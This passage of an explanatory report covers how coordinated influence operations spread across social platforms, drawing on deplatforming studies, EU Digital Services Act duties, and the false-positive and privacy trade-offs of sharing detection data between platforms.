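A smaller effort by both platforms works better than a large one by A alone. If each cut its R by a quarter, to 0.6, reach per seed would be 3.6 with strong crossing and 2.7 with weak crossing, wherever the operator placed the seeds. When A acts alone, the operator can still reach 6.3 per seed with strong crossing, or 5.2 with weak crossing, by placing the seeds on B.

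Reducing the number of messages that cross between platforms would also help, as the "Before" column of the table shows. How much it helps depends on the platforms' relative size, according to *Preventing the Spread of Online Harms* (Xu, Hui and colleagues, 2022). The paper models communities such as Facebook pages, which link to one another until moderators break up whole clusters. Harmful material spreads through the system if a number similar to R is above 1. With the values from one of the paper's examples, its simpler formula gives 1.28 when communities link across platforms as readily as within them. If links across platforms are a fifth as likely, it gives 0.77 for two platforms of equal size, but 1.09 if one platform has 90% of the communities. The larger platform can then sustain the spread by itself.

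The two-platform example assumes that B offers the operator as good an audience as A. *Misinformation Regulation in the Presence of Competition between Social Media Platforms* (2024) models the more common choice, in which a news source either obeys a popular platform's strict rules or moves to an alternative with a smaller audience.

Halving R may also take more than halving exposure to harmful posts. *Hate in the Time of Algorithms* (2025), which combines a large experiment with a model of users' behaviour, found that a 1% cut in exposure to toxic posts reduced toxic sharing by only 0.16%. It concludes that regulation has to cover several platforms at once because users can switch between them.

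### What happened after real removals

On 8 January 2021, two days after the attack on the US Capitol, Twitter removed 70,000 accounts. *Explaining Twitter’s inability to effectively moderate content during the COVID-19 pandemic* reports that the odds of a post coming from the community of right-wing leaders that had included President Trump's account then fell to about a seventh of what earlier data predicted. Part of the fall later reversed.

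Some people whom Twitter banned became active on Gettr, a small platform popular with the far right. *The systemic impact of deplatforming on social media* (Mekacher, Falkenberg and Baronchelli, 2023) compared 454 verified Gettr users whom Twitter had banned with 1,588 who still had Twitter accounts. On an average day, 53% of the banned users were active on Gettr, compared with 10% of the others, who mostly stayed on Twitter. The two groups posted similar content, and neither became much more toxic over time.

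The study includes only banned users who joined Gettr, so it cannot show how many others gave up. Those who joined found a much smaller audience. About 785,000 people had posted on Gettr, and an average of only 4% of those without verified accounts were active each day.

A move can also change a community. Reddit's r/The_Donald and r/Incels both moved to their own websites, and *Do Platform Migrations Compromise Content Moderation?* (2020) found significantly more signs of radicalisation in the r/The_Donald community after its move, even after allowing for differences between members who moved and those who didn't. Closing a whole platform may achieve little if its users can go to similar ones, as *Deplatforming did not decrease Parler users’ activity on fringe social media* suggests. That paper also points out that earlier studies mostly counted posts, so they could miss people who kept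 reading harmful content without posting. Researchers have yet to agree on whether removals work, as *Post-January 6 deplatforming shows long-term effects on ideological polarization among Twitter users* notes.

Material can also return to the platform that removed it. *Online hate network spreads malicious COVID-19 content* (Velásquez, Leahy and colleagues, 2021) mapped 1,245 hate communities on Facebook, Instagram, VKontakte, Telegram, Gab and 4Chan. Links joined 341 of them, or 27%, into a single network. Facebook automatically blocked links to 4Chan, but a Facebook user could link to a VKontakte group that linked to 4Chan. The map shows possible routes back to Facebook, but not how many people followed them.

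One platform's action can help others too. In January 2019, YouTube said that it would stop recommending potentially harmful videos but leave them online. Buntain, Bonneau and colleagues (2020), in *YouTube Recommendations and Effects on Sharing Across Online Social Platforms*, counted links to YouTube on Twitter and Reddit in the eight months around the announcement. Other researchers had identified conspiracy videos that YouTube was recommending less, and links to these became less common on both platforms, as the two-platform example predicts when messages cross. However, links to a wider set of videos from conspiracy channels became more common on Reddit, so some producers or viewers may have shifted to less obvious material. YouTube never published a list of the videos it stopped recommending, and something else may have caused part of the change.

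Most of these cases involve people who wanted to keep talking to each other. An operator wants to reach a particular audience and has no reason to follow banned supporters to a fringe site where everyone already agrees. The evidence from Gettr and Reddit may therefore overstate how readily an influence operation would move to such sites, but it is of little use for judging moves from one large platform to another.

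### What a platform can see alone

A platform can see which of its own accounts post the same links, when they post them and who responds. It normally can't see whether the same links appeared earlier elsewhere, whether a persona has accounts on other sites, or whether a campaign that has stopped posting is now active on another site. Missing information of this kind made Telegram look like the source of the rumour about pets in Springfield.

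Outside researchers can make some of these comparisons, but only with access to data. Cinus and colleagues obtained their Facebook posts through CrowdTangle, a tool that no longer exists. Mekacher and colleagues collected tweets through an interface that Twitter stopped offering for free in 2023.

The EU's Digital Services Act requires platforms and search engines with more than 45 million monthly users in the EU to assess and reduce the risks their services pose, including risks to elections. Article 40 lets approved researchers request data to study those risks. ChatGPT came under these rules in the summer of 2026 because it serves as a search engine, according to EU DisinfoLab's *Disinfo Update* (2026), which also calls the Act's crisis response patchy.

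These duties fall on each company separately. Article 35 lists cooperation with other platforms among the measures a company might take, but it does not oblige platform A to tell platform B which links or accounts it has found. The EU's voluntary code of conduct on disinformation asks signatories to exchange information about influence operations that cross platforms, but Twitter, now X, left it in 2023. Companies also work together on extremist content through the Global Internet Forum to Counter Terrorism. Velásquez and colleagues still considered removing such content across several sites an unsolved problem, and doubted that platforms founded in protest against moderation would ever join in.

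AI companies might provide another signal. EU DisinfoLab reports that they must now offer public tools for checking whether their systems made or edited a piece of content, but that only some have complied. Even a positive result would not show that the content belongs to a campaign, because many genuine users write with AI.

### Wrong removals and privacy

When fake accounts are rare, even an accurate detector can flag more genuine users than fake ones. Suppose a million users have accounts on both A and B, and 1,000 of them are personas. A's detector catches 90% of the personas and wrongly flags 0.5% of genuine users. It flags 900 personas and 4,995 genuine users, so 85% of those it flags are genuine.

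Sharing data could nearly solve this problem if the two platforms made unrelated mistakes. With an equally good detector on B, both would then flag 810 personas and only about 25 genuine users. But their mistakes are likely to be related, because activists who organise a protest on A probably organise it on B as well, posting the same links at the same time. If all 4,995 genuine users whom A wrongly flagged were such people, B might flag every one of them too, and the platforms would trust their results more even though accuracy had not improved.

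Schroeder and colleagues note that genuine grassroots activity often comes in bursts, and they expect swarms to learn to imitate its patterns. They also warn that people could discredit others by falsely calling them bots. They propose that detectors look for suspicious coordination without judging whether posts are true, and that public audits be used to prevent misuse. Auditors could at least measure how often a detector flags real protest movements.

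To compare the users they flag, A and B have to work out which accounts belong to the same person. Mekacher and colleagues matched Gettr users who had said they were also on Twitter, and a manual check found that 95% of the matches were correct. If platforms removed people based on matches this accurate, 50 of every 1,000 matches would link someone to a stranger's account. A correct match can also do harm by exposing someone who uses her own name on one platform and criticises her government anonymously on another.

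Platforms could avoid much of this by exchanging suspicious links without names. Velásquez and colleagues propose that pairs of platforms estimate how many indirect routes run between them and then each concentrate moderators on those routes. Material would have to take longer paths, giving moderators more time and more chances to catch it. The companies would not need to exchange sensitive data. However, the proposal is based on a mathematical model, not a trial, and without identities a defender can't tell how many separate seeds a group of accounts represents.

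Milder measures reduce the harm from mistakes. Schroeder and colleagues suggest letting users choose to label, hide or see less of posts that probably come from a swarm. *Control-Theoretic Content Moderation* (Tessa, Tardelli and colleagues, 2026) treats moderation as a series of adjustments, each chosen for its expected effect on several competing goals. This approach did best when it aimed to keep every goal near a target level. A platform could similarly slow the spread of a suspicious cluster's posts first and remove accounts only after a person has checked them. The check has to be quick, because the fake video about James Talarico had 850,000 viewers within a day.
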